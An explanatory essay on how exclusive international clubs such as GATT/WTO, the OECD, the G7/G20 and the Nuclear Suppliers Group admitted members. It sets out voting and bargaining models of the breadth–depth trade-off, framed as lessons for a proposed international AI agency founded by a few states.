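# How exclusive international clubs grew, and what that predicts for an AI agency founded by a few states

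## The four clubs and how large they became

International bodies often begin with a few governments that agree on rules and admit others later. A body is a club if its existing members decide which states may join. Some of the best-known international institutions are clubs. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 trade treaty, grew into the World Trade Organization (WTO). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) brings together mostly rich market economies. The Group of Seven (G7) brings together the leaders of seven industrial democracies, and the larger Group of Twenty (G20) has existed alongside it since 1999. The Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates the export controls of states that sell nuclear equipment.

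Of the four clubs, only GATT grew to include most of the world's states. The OECD and the Nuclear Suppliers Group grew but stayed selective. The G7 gained one lasting member after its first summit. When its governments wanted to include more countries, they set up the G20 alongside it. This record is useful now because several proposals would have a few states found an international AI agency and open it to the rest later.

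### What each body does and who founded it

Twenty-three governments concluded GATT in 1947 to cut tariffs, which are taxes on imports. The Congressional Research Service's *World Trade Organization* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, describes the treaty as part of a post-war effort led by the United States and Europe to build an open trading system with common rules. Not all the founders were rich. India, Pakistan, Brazil, Cuba and Burma had signed by the end of 1948, according to the WTO's *The 128 countries that had signed GATT by 1994*. The WTO replaced GATT on 1 January 1995. It administers the trade agreements, which now cover services and intellectual property as well as goods, and gives members a place to negotiate new ones and a procedure for settling disputes.

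The system's central rule, most-favoured-nation treatment, requires a member that gives a trade concession to one member to give it to all. If Japan cuts its tariff on Canadian timber from 10 to 5 per cent, it must charge 5 per cent on Brazilian timber too. There are exceptions, including free trade agreements and better terms for developing countries, and the US government now calls the principle unsuitable for the present era. Even so, 72 per cent of world trade in goods still takes place on most-favoured-nation terms, according to the Congressional Research Service.

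The OECD grew out of an organisation for Europe's economic recovery after the Second World War. Eighteen European states (counting Turkey), the United States and Canada signed its convention in Paris in December 1960. The preamble to the *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (OECD, 1960) lists all twenty. The organisation collects data, reviews its members' policies and draws up common standards on subjects such as trade, education and the environment. It can make decisions that bind its members, as well as non-binding recommendations.

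The G7 has no treaty and no permanent staff. It began in November 1975, when the leaders of France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States met at Rambouillet, near Paris, to discuss the world economy. Canada joined in 1976. Russia took part from the late 1990s until 2014, when the other members excluded it over Crimea. The G20 started in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors, after financial crises in Asia and elsewhere, and became a summit of leaders in 2008. It now consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union (The News International, *United States’ G20 summit sees an unexpected twist over IMF attendance*, 2026).

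India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Canada and the United States maintained that India had used material they had supplied, which it had promised to use only for peaceful purposes. In 1975, seven supplier states began meeting in London: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, published the group's own history as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The history describes two sets of guidelines, one for reactors, nuclear fuel and other items made for nuclear use, and one for goods with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The guidelines are not legally binding, but each government undertakes to apply them through its own law and decides on its own export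 licences.

| Body | Founded | Founders | Members now | Rule for admitting members | Rule for ordinary decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATT, since 1995 the WTO | 1947 | 23 | 166 | Two-thirds of members approve the terms of entry | Consensus, with a majority vote if consensus fails |
| OECD | 1960 | 20 | 38 | Unanimous invitation from the members | Mutual agreement; a decision does not bind a member that abstains |
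| G7 | 1975 | 6 | 7 | No written rule; existing members agree | Consensus |
| G20 | 1999 | 19 states and the European Union | 19 states, the European Union and the African Union | No written rule; existing members agree | Consensus |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 7 | 48 | Consensus | Consensus |

The WTO admits customs territories as well as states, so its 166 members include the European Union, Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The other 162 all belong to the United Nations, which has 193 members. The OECD has 38 members and is in entry talks with Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, Indonesia, Peru, Romania and Thailand. *România ar putea deveni membră OCDE până la sfârșitul anului 2026* (Dumitrescu, 2026) reported on 30 November that Romania could become a member by the end of the year. Sources differ slightly on when the Nuclear Suppliers Group began. The group's *Participants* page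 lists the seven founders under 1974, while its own history dates the first London meetings to 1975.

About five in six UN member states belong to the WTO, a quarter to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and a fifth to the OECD. GATT and the Nuclear Suppliers Group both grew about sevenfold, but GATT started with a much larger share of the world's states, since 23 governments concluded the treaty when the United Nations had only 57 members. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has not admitted a new member since Serbia joined in 2013.

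### How a state gets in

Accession is the procedure by which a state joins an existing treaty or organisation. For example, the OECD Council, on which every member has an ambassador, opened accession talks with Romania in 2022. If the Council invites it to join, Romania will become a member on the day it deposits its signed instrument of accession with the French government, which keeps the OECD Convention.

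The clubs' entry requirements differ a good deal. Under the WTO's founding agreement (1994), any state may apply, and so may any customs territory that runs its own trade policy. The applicant negotiates terms with the members, and a two-thirds majority of them can approve the result, so the rules allow a state to join over the objections of almost a third of the membership. A member can refuse, at the moment of entry, to apply the WTO agreements between itself and the newcomer. Practice is stricter than the voting rule, because in November 1995 the members agreed to seek consensus on accessions first and to vote only if that failed.

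Any one member of the OECD can keep a state out, because the OECD convention requires a unanimous invitation. A member may abstain only if the Council has first agreed unanimously to allow it in that case.

Any one member government can also block a new country from joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under a procedure the group adopted at Lucerne in 1993, members must agree by consensus to invite a country, and the newcomer must accept both sets of guidelines in full, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. Members are also supposed to consider whether the applicant can supply the items on the group's lists, whether its laws include working export controls, and whether it belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons) or an equivalent. Meeting these criteria does not entitle a country to join. Members have discussed admitting India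 since 2011, according to *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2017), but India is still not among the 48 members.

The comparison gives only a little support to the idea that the WTO is larger because its admission rule is easier. The Nuclear Suppliers Group grew from 7 members to 48 although any member could block a newcomer, and the WTO has in practice admitted its latest members by consensus. A trade treaty and a group of nuclear exporters also differ in what a state gains by joining and what existing members gain by admitting it.

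The G7 and the G20 have no accession procedure. Membership rests on custom, which gives unusual power to each year's host. Bloomberg (2025) notes that the G20 host largely sets the agenda and has wide latitude to invite guests. The United States, host for 2026, held the first preparatory meeting in December 2025 without South Africa, a member, and with Poland as the only full guest, as Asianet Newsable (2025) reported. Its list for the leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December does the same, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). Martin and Cele (2025) wrote that a leader choosing which members may attend could breach long-established protocol, but South Africa has no treaty to appeal to. The 19 countries in the table are the customary members, including South Africa, although it is not expected in Miami.

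### How members decide

Under consensus, a proposal passes only if no member at the meeting "formally objects to the proposed decision", in the WTO's wording. Silence and absence both count as assent, so consensus requires less than a unanimous vote in favour, but a single government can still block a decision. In March 2026 Brazil and Turkey blocked a proposal to extend a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions until 2030. WTO members had renewed the ban periodically since 1998.

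If WTO members can't reach consensus, the WTO agreement allows them to vote, with one vote each and a simple majority for most matters, but they hardly ever do. In the OECD, a member that doesn't want to take part in a decision can abstain, and the rest go ahead without it. The IAEA document on the Nuclear Suppliers Group mentions consensus, but neither voting nor abstention.

The same formula makes agreement harder as a club grows, because each new member is one more government that can object. Seven states in London could settle a text among themselves more easily than the WTO's 166 members can. The WTO's last general round of trade negotiations opened in 2001 and ended in stalemate in 2015, and the Congressional Research Service lists the diversity of the membership as one reason.

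The founders' rules are the obligations and procedures, including decision procedures, that the first members set before others joined. A late joiner is a state that enters after those rules are fixed and must negotiate its entry. Founders can make their rules very hard to change. Most-favoured-nation treatment dates from the GATT of 1947, and the WTO agreement took over GATT's practice of consensus. Every WTO member must accept an amendment to the article on decision-making or to the most-favoured-nation clause before it takes effect, so even a state that joined last year can veto changes to rules it had no part in writing.

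### Breadth and depth

Two measures help compare such different clubs. The first is breadth, meaning how many of the relevant states belong. The WTO is very broad, since its members account for 98 per cent of world trade. A raw count of members can mislead, because which states are relevant depends on the club's purpose. The seven founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group were a tiny fraction of the world's states, but they included nearly all of those with the technology and industry to build nuclear weapons from scratch, according to *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The group was therefore broad from the start for the purpose it had in 1975. It now has 48 members, but India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons and advanced nuclear industries, are outside it.

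Depth is how much an agreement changes what its members would otherwise do. A state that has a 4 per cent tariff on imported steel and promises never to charge more than 10 per cent has given up very little. If it promises to cut the tariff to 2 per cent, the agreement is deeper. Depth is harder to observe than breadth because nobody can see what a government would have done without the agreement. The best evidence comes from cases where a member clearly wanted to do something else.

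Russia's trade with India is one example. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that its members would sell nuclear items to states without recognised nuclear-weapon status only if those states put all their nuclear activities under IAEA inspection. India had not done so, but Russia sent fuel for two Indian reactors in 2001, arguing that the guidelines allowed exceptions for safety. Almost all the other members thought this broke the rules, and Russia suspended the supply in 2004. In 2006 it invoked the exception again, met little opposition and shipped the fuel. So the rule, backed by the other members' disapproval, seems to have changed Russia's behaviour for about two years.

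Depth can also vary within a single body. Every WTO member must accept the main trade agreements, but some other agreements bind only the members that sign them. One of these opens part of government purchasing to foreign bidders and binds 49 of the WTO's 166 members.

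## The case for starting small and admitting others later

Governments that create an agreement usually want it to be both deep and broad. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argued that the order in which states join affects how deep and broad it becomes. Scholars had by then written much more about why states want multilateral bodies than about how those bodies choose members, how fast they grow and how growth affects cooperation. Founders may have many reasons to start small, but Downs and colleagues focused on one, which is that starting small can be a rational way to reach deep cooperation among many states.

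Sequential construction means founding an agreement with its strongest supporters and admitting the others one group at a time. An inclusive agreement covers nearly all the intended states from the start.

### How the voting model works

Modeling the founding of a treaty in full would be very hard. Downs and colleagues point out that a world of 50 states contains more than two million possible groups of five, any of which might bargain its way to an agreement. They instead study the simpler question of what happens when members vote on how much cooperation a treaty should require.

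The model ranks states by how much cooperation they want. State 1 wants the most and state n, the last, wants the least. The treaty sets a single level for every member, an assumption that Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed to be essential to the result. Each state prefers levels closer to its own ideal, and changing the level takes a share z of the votes. Two numbers then mark out the levels that no vote can overturn:

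U = zn, rounded up to a whole number

L = n − U + 1

U is the number of votes needed to pass a change. Once the treaty lies anywhere from state L's ideal to state U's ideal, neither the states that want more cooperation nor those that want less have enough votes to change it.

Suppose 31 states found a treaty together and a two-thirds vote can change it. A change then needs 21 votes, which makes U 21 and L 11. If the treaty stands at state 21's ideal, only the 20 states ahead of it want to go further, one short of the 21 needed. If it stands at state 11's ideal, only the 20 states behind it want to weaken it, again one short. Anywhere between those points, neither side has enough votes to change the treaty.

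Such a treaty is likely to start near the level preferred by state 16, in the middle of the group, where as many states want more cooperation as want less. If governments later want more, the two-thirds rule slows the change. Suppose state 1 wants a 31 per cent cut in pollution, state 2 wants 30 per cent, and so on down to 1 per cent for state 31. The treaty begins at state 16's figure, 16 per cent. If every state then comes to want a cut five points larger, 20 states want more than 16 per cent, but they need 21 votes. State 21 now wants exactly 16 per cent, and it joins them only when every state's preferred cut rises by a sixth point. From then on the treaty follows the wishes of state 21, which is well into the reluctant half of the group.

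Five keen founders would do better. States 1 to 5 would settle on the 29 per cent cut that state 3 wants. They could also deepen the treaty more easily, because the two-thirds majority they need is only four votes. If every state came to want a cut two points larger, the five would raise theirs, while the 31 would need a shift of six points.

But the treaty binds only five states. If all 31 states pollute equally and outsiders do nothing, five states cutting by 29 per cent reduce the total by less than 5 per cent, while the inclusive treaty reduces it by 16 per cent. The founders therefore need other states to join without weakening the treaty.

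Under majority rule they can't prevent it. Once they have admitted states 6 to 15, the middle member is state 8, and the treaty moves from state 3's ideal to state 8's. A two-thirds rule slows the slide if the newcomers enter one at a time, keenest first. Applying the formula at each stage gives this path:

| Members | Votes needed for a change | Levels no vote can overturn | Where the treaty stands |
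|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | States 2 to 4 | State 3 |
| 8 | 6 | States 3 to 6 | State 3 |
| 9 | 6 | States 4 to 6 | State 4 |
| 12 | 8 | States 5 to 8 | State 5 |
| 15 | 10 | States 6 to 10 | State 6 |

The first three newcomers do not change the treaty's level. The ninth member gives the states that want a weaker treaty their sixth vote, and the level falls to about state 4's ideal. With 15 members, the level is near state 6's ideal, which in the pollution example is a 26 per cent cut, compared with 24 per cent under majority rule.

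Admitting states one at a time matters a great deal. If all ten newcomers joined on the same day, they would have the ten votes needed to rewrite the treaty on their own. State 6, the keenest of them, would accept any level closer to its ideal than the existing one. With evenly spaced ideals, the ten could therefore move the treaty almost to state 9's level, which is worse for the founders than majority rule.

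The formula also implies that the advantage can disappear. Once the club has its 15 members, the treaty stays at 26 per cent until state 10 wants more than that. A treaty founded by the same 15 states together would have started at 24 per cent and caught up by then, which in the example takes a four-point rise in what every state wants. Sequential construction gives a treaty a head start, which is larger if the founders deepen the treaty before they let others in.

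### What happens under consensus

Governments seldom vote on treaty levels, and a government that loses a vote can refuse to sign, as Gilligan also points out. Most of the bodies in this history decide by consensus, so every member must accept a change, which is the case z = 1 in the formula. U then equals n and L equals 1, so the protected range runs from the keenest member to the most reluctant.

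Suppose five founders have agreed on the treaty depth that state 3 prefers, ten more states join, and any change requires unanimity. States 1, 2 and 3 would object to weakening the treaty, while state 3 and all the less willing states would object to deepening it. The founders' level therefore stays fixed, however many states join and in whatever order, unless even the least willing member wants to go further or even the keenest wants to retreat. This result applies the formula to a different voting rule from that of Downs and colleagues, who, as Gilligan notes, assume two-thirds majority voting.

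Consensus therefore protects founders better than a two-thirds rule does, but founders have to get the treaty right before they admit other states, because any deep obligation they leave for later will need the agreement of states that may not want it. A single objection can block a proposal in the WTO and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and less easily in the OECD, where members can abstain.

The formula describes what a treaty requires on paper, but the treaty's effect can fade even if those requirements stay the same. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021) estimates how much more two countries traded when both belonged to GATT or the WTO, and how that effect changed as membership grew. In one of its main estimates, shared GATT membership was associated with about 20 per cent more trade when the treaty had ten active members. By around 1964, when it had about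 60, the effect was no longer statistically significant. For the WTO, the estimate fell from nearly 50 per cent in 1995, when the paper counts 98 members, to a statistically insignificant level in 2005, when there were about 148.

Bearce and colleagues attribute this to consensus, which made it hard to write new rules and enforce old ones. Under GATT, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. Governments that had promised to limit tariffs could also protect their industries by other means, because members had failed to agree to ban them. A more demanding statistical method again showed the WTO's effect shrinking as its membership grew, but showed no positive effect for GATT at any size. The estimates also can't show whether admitting members in a different order would have helped, because they account only for the number of members.

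### The evidence from Europe and other regions

The European Union grew out of a community that six states founded in the 1950s. According to Gilligan, it began with so few partly because other European governments were unwilling to integrate their economies as far. Kelley (2010) found in *The Role of Membership Rules in Regional Organizations* that the EU kept deepening cooperation while it took in new members, which is good evidence that a body can do both.

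The European Union's history is weaker evidence that starting small caused integration to deepen. Integration could have deepened for many other reasons, and we cannot compare the European Union with a version founded by all its later members at once. Founders also choose how to start, and they may prefer to start small on subjects where a few governments already want strict rules. Those agreements might have been deep however they began.

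Studies of regional organisations give the argument mixed support. Kelley found some that started small and succeeded, and no large one that had reached the same degree of integration all at once. African governments, for example, agreed in 1991 to create a single monetary zone for the continent by 2028, but progress was so uneven that some states formed faster groups. However, the Andean Community and many of Africa's smaller groupings also started small but have achieved rather little. Kelley concludes that adding members does harm mainly when the new states have very different wishes and capacities, which is close to the assumption in the voting model.

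Slapin and Gray (2014), in *Depth, ambition and width in regional economic organizations*, used a survey of experts to compare these organizations and found no relation between the number of members and the depth of cooperation. This counts against any simple rule that large groups cooperate only shallowly. It counts less against starting small and admitting others later, because an organization that is large now may have begun with a few states. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that differences among the members of a large group keep its first trade agreement shallow, but they expect no such effect in follow-up agreements.

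### Whether outsiders come round

Starting small and admitting others later depends on outsiders coming to want roughly what the founders want. If they don't, the founders must either keep the group small or admit states that will weaken the treaty or, if decisions require consensus, block changes to it. The model assumes this convergence will happen, and that is probably the assumption that most needs checking case by case.

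Founders can set strict entry criteria and ask an applicant to change its laws or policies before it joins, when it has the most reason to comply. Kelley judges that pressure before entry generally works better than trying to change a state's behaviour after it has joined. This pressure only works on governments that want to join.

Founders also need to know which applicants have really come to agree with them. In the voting examples, founders can see every state's preferred policy and admit the keenest states first. *The Dynamics of Enlargement in International Organizations*, by Gray, Lindstädt and Slapin, uses a computer simulation in which members can't see these preferences clearly. Each member supports applicants that it expects to move policy closer to what it wants, and its guesses get worse the further an applicant's real position is from its own. One or two unusual entrants can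 then shift an organisation permanently, because they in turn support applicants like themselves.

One example Gray and colleagues give is Mercosur, which Brazil, Argentina, Paraguay and Uruguay founded in 1991 with a programme of freer markets. It later admitted Venezuela under Hugo Chávez. Brazil and Argentina were attracted by Venezuela's oil after their own economic crises. A former Brazilian foreign minister called the decision "a tremendous error" and said the members had believed they could influence Chávez. Gray and colleagues describe their argument as primarily theoretical, and their simulation illustrates it more than tests it. In the simulation, groups with a narrow range of founders misjudge applicants less often and change less as they grow, which gives founders a further reason to begin with similar states.

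Starting small and admitting others later probably suits security bodies less well than trade or environmental ones. A few states that cut pollution or tariffs among themselves can gain something even if others hold back. In arms control, the state least willing to accept limits may be the one the others most fear, and they may refuse limits until it accepts them too. The Nuclear Suppliers Group included the Soviet Union from the start, despite the Cold War, because if only some suppliers had banned sales, buyers could have turned to the rest.

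## The case for inviting most states at the start

In the voting model behind the case for starting small, every member has the same level of cooperation. Gilligan argues that once states can take on different duties, there is no longer a trade-off between admitting more members and cooperating more deeply. If so, founders who leave out reluctant states lose what those states would have contributed and gain no depth in return.

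### When every member must do the same

Gilligan illustrates the trade-off with eleven states, ranked from least to most by how much pollution they want to put into a shared body of water. Under simple majority voting, the full group settles on the level state 6 prefers, while a club of the first five settles on the lower level state 3 prefers.

In this picture, states 1 and 2 would pollute less than state 3 even without a treaty, so the five-state treaty lets them pollute more than before and still comply. Few multilateral agreements work like this. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, for example, set a different limit on greenhouse gases for each member.

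### When each state bargains over its own level

In Gilligan's alternative model, each state has a preferred level for its own pollution and wants every other state to emit nothing. Its utility, meaning how well off it is, is:

U = −(x − z)² − (the sum of the squares of the other states' emissions)

Here x is what the state emits and z is what it would like to emit. Because of the squares, a state loses very little by giving up its first tonne, while the first tonne a heavy polluter cuts helps the others a lot. Without a treaty, every state emits z.

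A randomly chosen state starts the bargaining by proposing which states to invite and how much each may emit. If they all accept, the treaty takes effect. If any state refuses, nobody cuts emissions yet, and a new random draw picks the next proposer. Members punish cheating by returning to their old emissions for a fixed period. The proposer therefore offers each state just enough to make it sign and comply.

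Suppose states A and B each want to emit 10 tonnes and state C wants to emit 20. The table gives each state's loss, which is the formula with the minus signs removed, so lower is better. The treaties are simple illustrations, not the exact bargains the model predicts.

| Arrangement | A and B each emit | C emits | Cost to A and to B | Cost to C | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 10 | 20 | 500 | 200 | 40 |
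| A and B only | 5 | 20 | 450 | 50 | 30 |
| C joins, A and B unchanged | 5 | 16 | 306 | 66 | 26 |
| All three cut further | 3 | 14 | 254 | 54 | 20 |

On their own, A and B do best by cutting to 5 tonnes each. If C then joins and cuts from 20 to 16, A and B have no reason to relax their own limits. C wants a generous limit for itself, but it also wants clean neighbours, so letting A and B pollute more would make the treaty less attractive to it. C's cut lowers the cost to A and B from 450 to 306 without any extra cuts by them. They can now accept deeper cuts in exchange for a bigger cut by C, and the treaty in the last row is better for all three than the one above it.

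If all three had to emit the same amount, C would not sign at any level, because its cost would be at least 267, compared with 200 without a treaty. A and B would have to leave C out, and the trade-off would return. A common formula is less restrictive than a common level. If each state cut its emissions by a third, C's cost would fall to 133, and it could accept.

Gilligan works through a similar case with four keen states that would each like to emit 1 unit and a reluctant fifth that would like to emit 2. When all five join, the proposer emits 0.51, the other three keen states emit 0.11 each, and the reluctant state emits 1.34. If the four keen states could commit to excluding the fifth, the three that did not write the proposal would cut only to 0.33 each, and total emissions would be 3.47 instead of 2.18. The proposer's own duty is lighter in the larger treaty, at 0.51 instead of 0.47,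 because the proposer keeps part of the gain. Gilligan proves that adding a member never weakens the duties of existing members other than the proposer.

The result also depends on the rule that nothing happens until every invited state accepts. In the three-state example, C's cost would be 50 if it stayed out while A and B cut to 5 tonnes, but 54 if it signed the treaty in the last row. It signs only because refusing would mean no treaty and a cost of 200. Real treaties usually take effect without every relevant state, a limitation Gilligan acknowledges. A and B might still win C over with a better offer. If they cut to 2 tonnes and asked C for 15, C's cost would be 33, which is lower than if it stayed out, and theirs would be 293, still well below 450.

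### GATT, the IMF and the ozone treaty

GATT's 23 founders made up about 60 per cent of the world's market economies in 1947 and accounted for a much larger share of world trade. They included India, which Gilligan counts among the most protectionist states of the time. Gilligan found no sign that the core members had kept any state out for being too protectionist, and GATT did not require all members to charge the same tariffs.

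However, Gilligan's model covers benefits that reach everyone, such as cleaner water, whereas a government can withhold tariff cuts from outsiders. Gilligan expects the result to hold for trade but did not model it. Estimates by Bearce and colleagues suggest that GATT had less effect on trade as it grew, but they accept that it was arguably both the deepest and the widest trade agreement when it began. They also cite earlier work by two of them, which found that wider agreements tended to be deeper on paper at their founding. A large founding group may therefore do less harm to depth than later growth under consensus.

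The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which the wartime allies designed to stabilise exchange rates and lend to countries short of foreign currency, also began with a wide membership. Gilligan counts 39 states, about 89 per cent of market economies. The number depends on the date. Jonas (2026), in *80 Years Since the Inaugural IMF Meeting*, counts 38 members at the meeting in March 1946, while the IMF's *Becoming a Universal Institution* gives 40 original members by the end of that year.

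The IMF's early practice fits Gilligan's model quite well, because its members had different duties. The IMF agreed an exchange rate with each member separately, and in 1946 it gave seven countries, including Brazil, China and Greece, more time at their request. Members could also keep restrictions on foreign payments during a transitional period. Until February 1961, only Canada, the United States and some Central American countries had accepted the full duty to make their currencies convertible, according to the Bank of England's *International Monetary Fund*. The IMF had many members from the start, but one of its main obligations bound only a few of them for about 15 years.

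Gilligan's third example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limits chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. By the end of 1988, 29 countries and the European Economic Community had joined. They accounted for 83 per cent of estimated world consumption of the chemicals, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Director of the United Nations Environment Programme* (1989); Gilligan gives 82 per cent. The treaty (reproduced by the legal database PacLII) at first limited each member's consumption to its own 1986 level, so members had different limits under the same formula.

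The protocol also reduced the risk that a few states would cut consumption while the rest did nothing. It could take effect only after at least 11 states had ratified it, and those states had to account for two-thirds of 1986 consumption. But supporters of starting small could also cite this example, since most states were still outside the treaty when it began. It was broad because its members included most of the heavy users.

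Demanding treaties do seem to put some states off. Spilker and Koubi studied how 162 countries responded to 220 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000, and found that legally "hard" treaties deterred ratification. Asking more of members can therefore mean having fewer of them, even in environmental policy, where states can often take on different targets.

### Whether those bound by rules should help write them

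Another argument for inviting most states at the start is that it is fairer, because states should have a say in rules that will bind them. Late joiners have no such say. Developing countries drew on this kind of grievance in their 1964 campaign for better terms in world trade.

Harry Dexter White, the US Treasury official in charge of negotiating the IMF's founding treaty, argued for open membership in his 1942 draft plan. He wrote that a country's economic system should not bar it from joining, and that "to exclude a country such as Russia would be an egregious error". This principle would let countries join, but not necessarily help write the rules. Still, 45 countries took part in the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, which negotiated the treaty. Five of them, including the Soviet Union, then chose not to join.

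An invitation doesn't give every state equal influence. In Gilligan's model, five identical states take part, and each would like to emit 1 unit. The state that writes the proposal ends up emitting 0.49 units and the others 0.25, so the proposer makes a much smaller cut.

Different duties for different states can also be unfair. In the example with one reluctant state, the three keen states that did not write the treaty cut their emissions by 89 per cent, while the reluctant one cuts its own by 33 per cent. A state that expects this has a reason to exaggerate its reluctance. Gilligan's model leaves out this problem because all states in it know one another's preferences.

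### When a leading state prefers a narrow agreement

Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, treat equal effort as the fair and natural rule. In their model, a leading state asks every contributor for the same effort, and larger states produce more with it. A state of size w that makes effort a adds w × aᵇ to a common good and bears a burden of aᶜ. Because b is less than 1 and c is more than 1, the burden rises faster than the benefit as the leader asks for more.

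Every state enjoys the common good, including those that contribute nothing. A given effort burdens a small state as much as a large one, but the small state's contribution hardly changes the total, so small states are the most tempted to stay out. The more effort the leader demands, the larger a state must be for joining to be worthwhile. This creates a trade-off between breadth and depth, even though states contribute different amounts.

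Stone and colleagues' model predicts that a larger leading state will prefer a narrower, deeper agreement. In their simulations of a world with many small states, increasing the leader's size from about a third to a half of the other states' combined size raised the effort it demanded from 1.80 to 2.86 and reduced the members' share of the other states' combined size from 44 to 32 per cent. A large leader wants deeper cooperation. It also finds it harder to threaten to stop contributing if a small state cheats, because it would lose much more by stopping than the small state's contribution is worth.

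The prediction changes if the leader can easily deny the benefits to states that don't contribute. Every state in the model then has a reason to join, and the largest leaders prefer this arrangement.

Stone and colleagues accept Gilligan's point that an agreement could include every country if each had its own quota. They set this possibility aside partly because real agreements often leave states out, and partly because bargaining over separate quotas is inefficient. They note that even the Kyoto Protocol's varied targets came from arguments about general rules, such as a different base year for post-communist countries and credits for forests. The two models therefore differ mainly in how far they assume governments can tailor duties to individual states.

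Even if founders must trade depth for breadth, breadth may be the better choice. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models treaties on shared problems such as climate change. It finds that broad, shallow agreements leave some states better off and none worse off than narrow, deep ones, although the broad agreements don't last as long.

The United States after 1945 is a difficult case for the prediction about large leaders, because it was extremely powerful and still built broad institutions. Stone and colleagues argue that, because of the Soviet threat, the United States would have lost too much by denying allies the economic benefits. That explanation does not fit the IMF's origins well, since in his 1942 plan White argued for including the Soviet Union.

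### Common standards and slow conferences

Inviting most states at the start makes most sense when each can contribute a different amount and every contribution helps. If all members must follow one rule, it makes more sense to start small. Gilligan's example is the European Community's common tariff on outside imports, which forced some members to raise their tariffs on goods such as frozen chicken. A single currency also needs a single monetary policy, and Europe's strict conditions for joining its monetary union may have been meant partly to keep out governments that would have tolerated more inflation.

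A complete ban, or a safety threshold that every product or site must meet, leaves little room for different levels of commitment, although founders could let some states adopt it later. If a reluctant state won't accept the common standard, founders must lower it for everyone, grant an exemption or leave that state out. An exemption can defeat the purpose, because a single nuclear supplier with lax rules can undermine everyone else's controls. By contrast, a state that cuts its pollution only slightly still helps its neighbours.

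Many bodies have some duties that vary between members and others that are the same for all. GATT's members could charge different tariffs, but the most-favoured-nation rule applied to all of them. Founders may therefore need to decide for each duty whether they can make allowances for reluctant states.

A wide founding conference may also take too long. Gilligan's model doesn't cover delay, because its states always accept the first proposal. After GATT's membership had grown, the Tokyo Round took 74 months, finishing in 1979, and the Uruguay Round lasted from 1986 to 1994. Bearce and colleagues attribute the Uruguay Round's completion to pressure from the United States and the European Community. Both rounds also covered harder subjects than GATT's founding talks, so the number of members was probably not the only cause of delay.

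The IMF took less time to set up. The Bretton Woods conference met in July 1944, and by the end of 1945 enough countries had ratified the treaty to create the fund, according to the IMF. But White had drafted a plan more than two years before the conference. Such preparation can speed up a large conference, but it also gives the government that writes the draft some of the proposer's advantage in Gilligan's model.

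## The case that alliances and the benefit on offer decide who gets in

The cases for starting small and for inviting most states both assume that founders plan membership to get a good treaty. A third view gives this planning less weight and holds that a club's growth depends on what the club provides, and that a state's chance of getting in depends on its alliances. The first claim comes from economics. The second comes from international relations research and has been tested on far more data.

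### How large a club should be

The economist James Buchanan's 1965 theory of clubs covers goods that fall between a sandwich, which only one person can eat, and national defence, which protects everyone in a country. Members share a benefit and can exclude others from it, but the benefit shrinks if the club grows too large. The Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) explains the theory with a swimming pool. Each new member lowers the bill for everyone else but makes the pool more crowded. The club is at its best size when the saving from one more member equals the harm from the added crowding.

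Suppose a pool costs $3,600 a year, the members split the bill equally, and each person who joins makes the pool worth $1 a year less to every member.

| Members | Each member's share of the bill | Each member's loss from crowding | Total cost to each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $120 | $30 | $150 |
| 60 | $60 | $60 | $120 |
| 90 | $40 | $90 | $130 |

The 60th member saves each of the others $1.02 and costs them $1 in crowding. The 61st would save them only 98 cents and still cost them $1, so the club should stop at 60. If the members built a pool twice as large for twice the price, and each new member added half as much crowding, the best size for the club would be 120. Members therefore have to choose the sizes of the pool and the club together.

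When a club of states gets crowded, its decisions often slow down. But new members can also add to the benefit, as when a state joins a trade agreement and brings another market. By this reasoning, a trade body should grow much larger than a private meeting of heads of government, which gets crowded very quickly.

Buchanan's model assumes that members are alike and that keeping others out costs nothing. Neither assumption suits states very well.

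### When outsiders can reach the benefit

Anghel and Jones (2025), in *The enlargement of international organizations*, argue that some organisations grow past the size that is optimal under club theory because outsiders want the benefit and can get at it without joining. The benefit is then what economists call a common-pool resource. As with a fishery, it is hard to keep people out, and whatever one person takes leaves less for the rest.

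*From Club to Commons* (Anghel and Jones, 2025) uses the European Union as its example. Foreign firms sell into the EU's single market, people migrate there, and the EU has signed agreements that give its neighbours partial access. The book describes how the EU made such agreements with Central and Eastern European countries in the 1990s, originally to avoid offering them membership. The agreements proved insufficient, and the EU turned to enlargement. A government that joins must follow the common rules and accept supervision by the other members, so admitting it gives the existing members more control over firms and people who already take part in their economy.

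This offers another explanation for why the EU deepened cooperation as it grew, a pattern that supporters of starting small cite as evidence for their view. In the voting model, newcomers tend to weaken the rules, but when more people use a shared resource, they need stricter rules to keep from exhausting it. Anghel and Jones, for example, describe the EU's 2009 Lisbon Treaty as in many ways a delayed response to the entry of Central and Eastern European states in 2004 and 2007.

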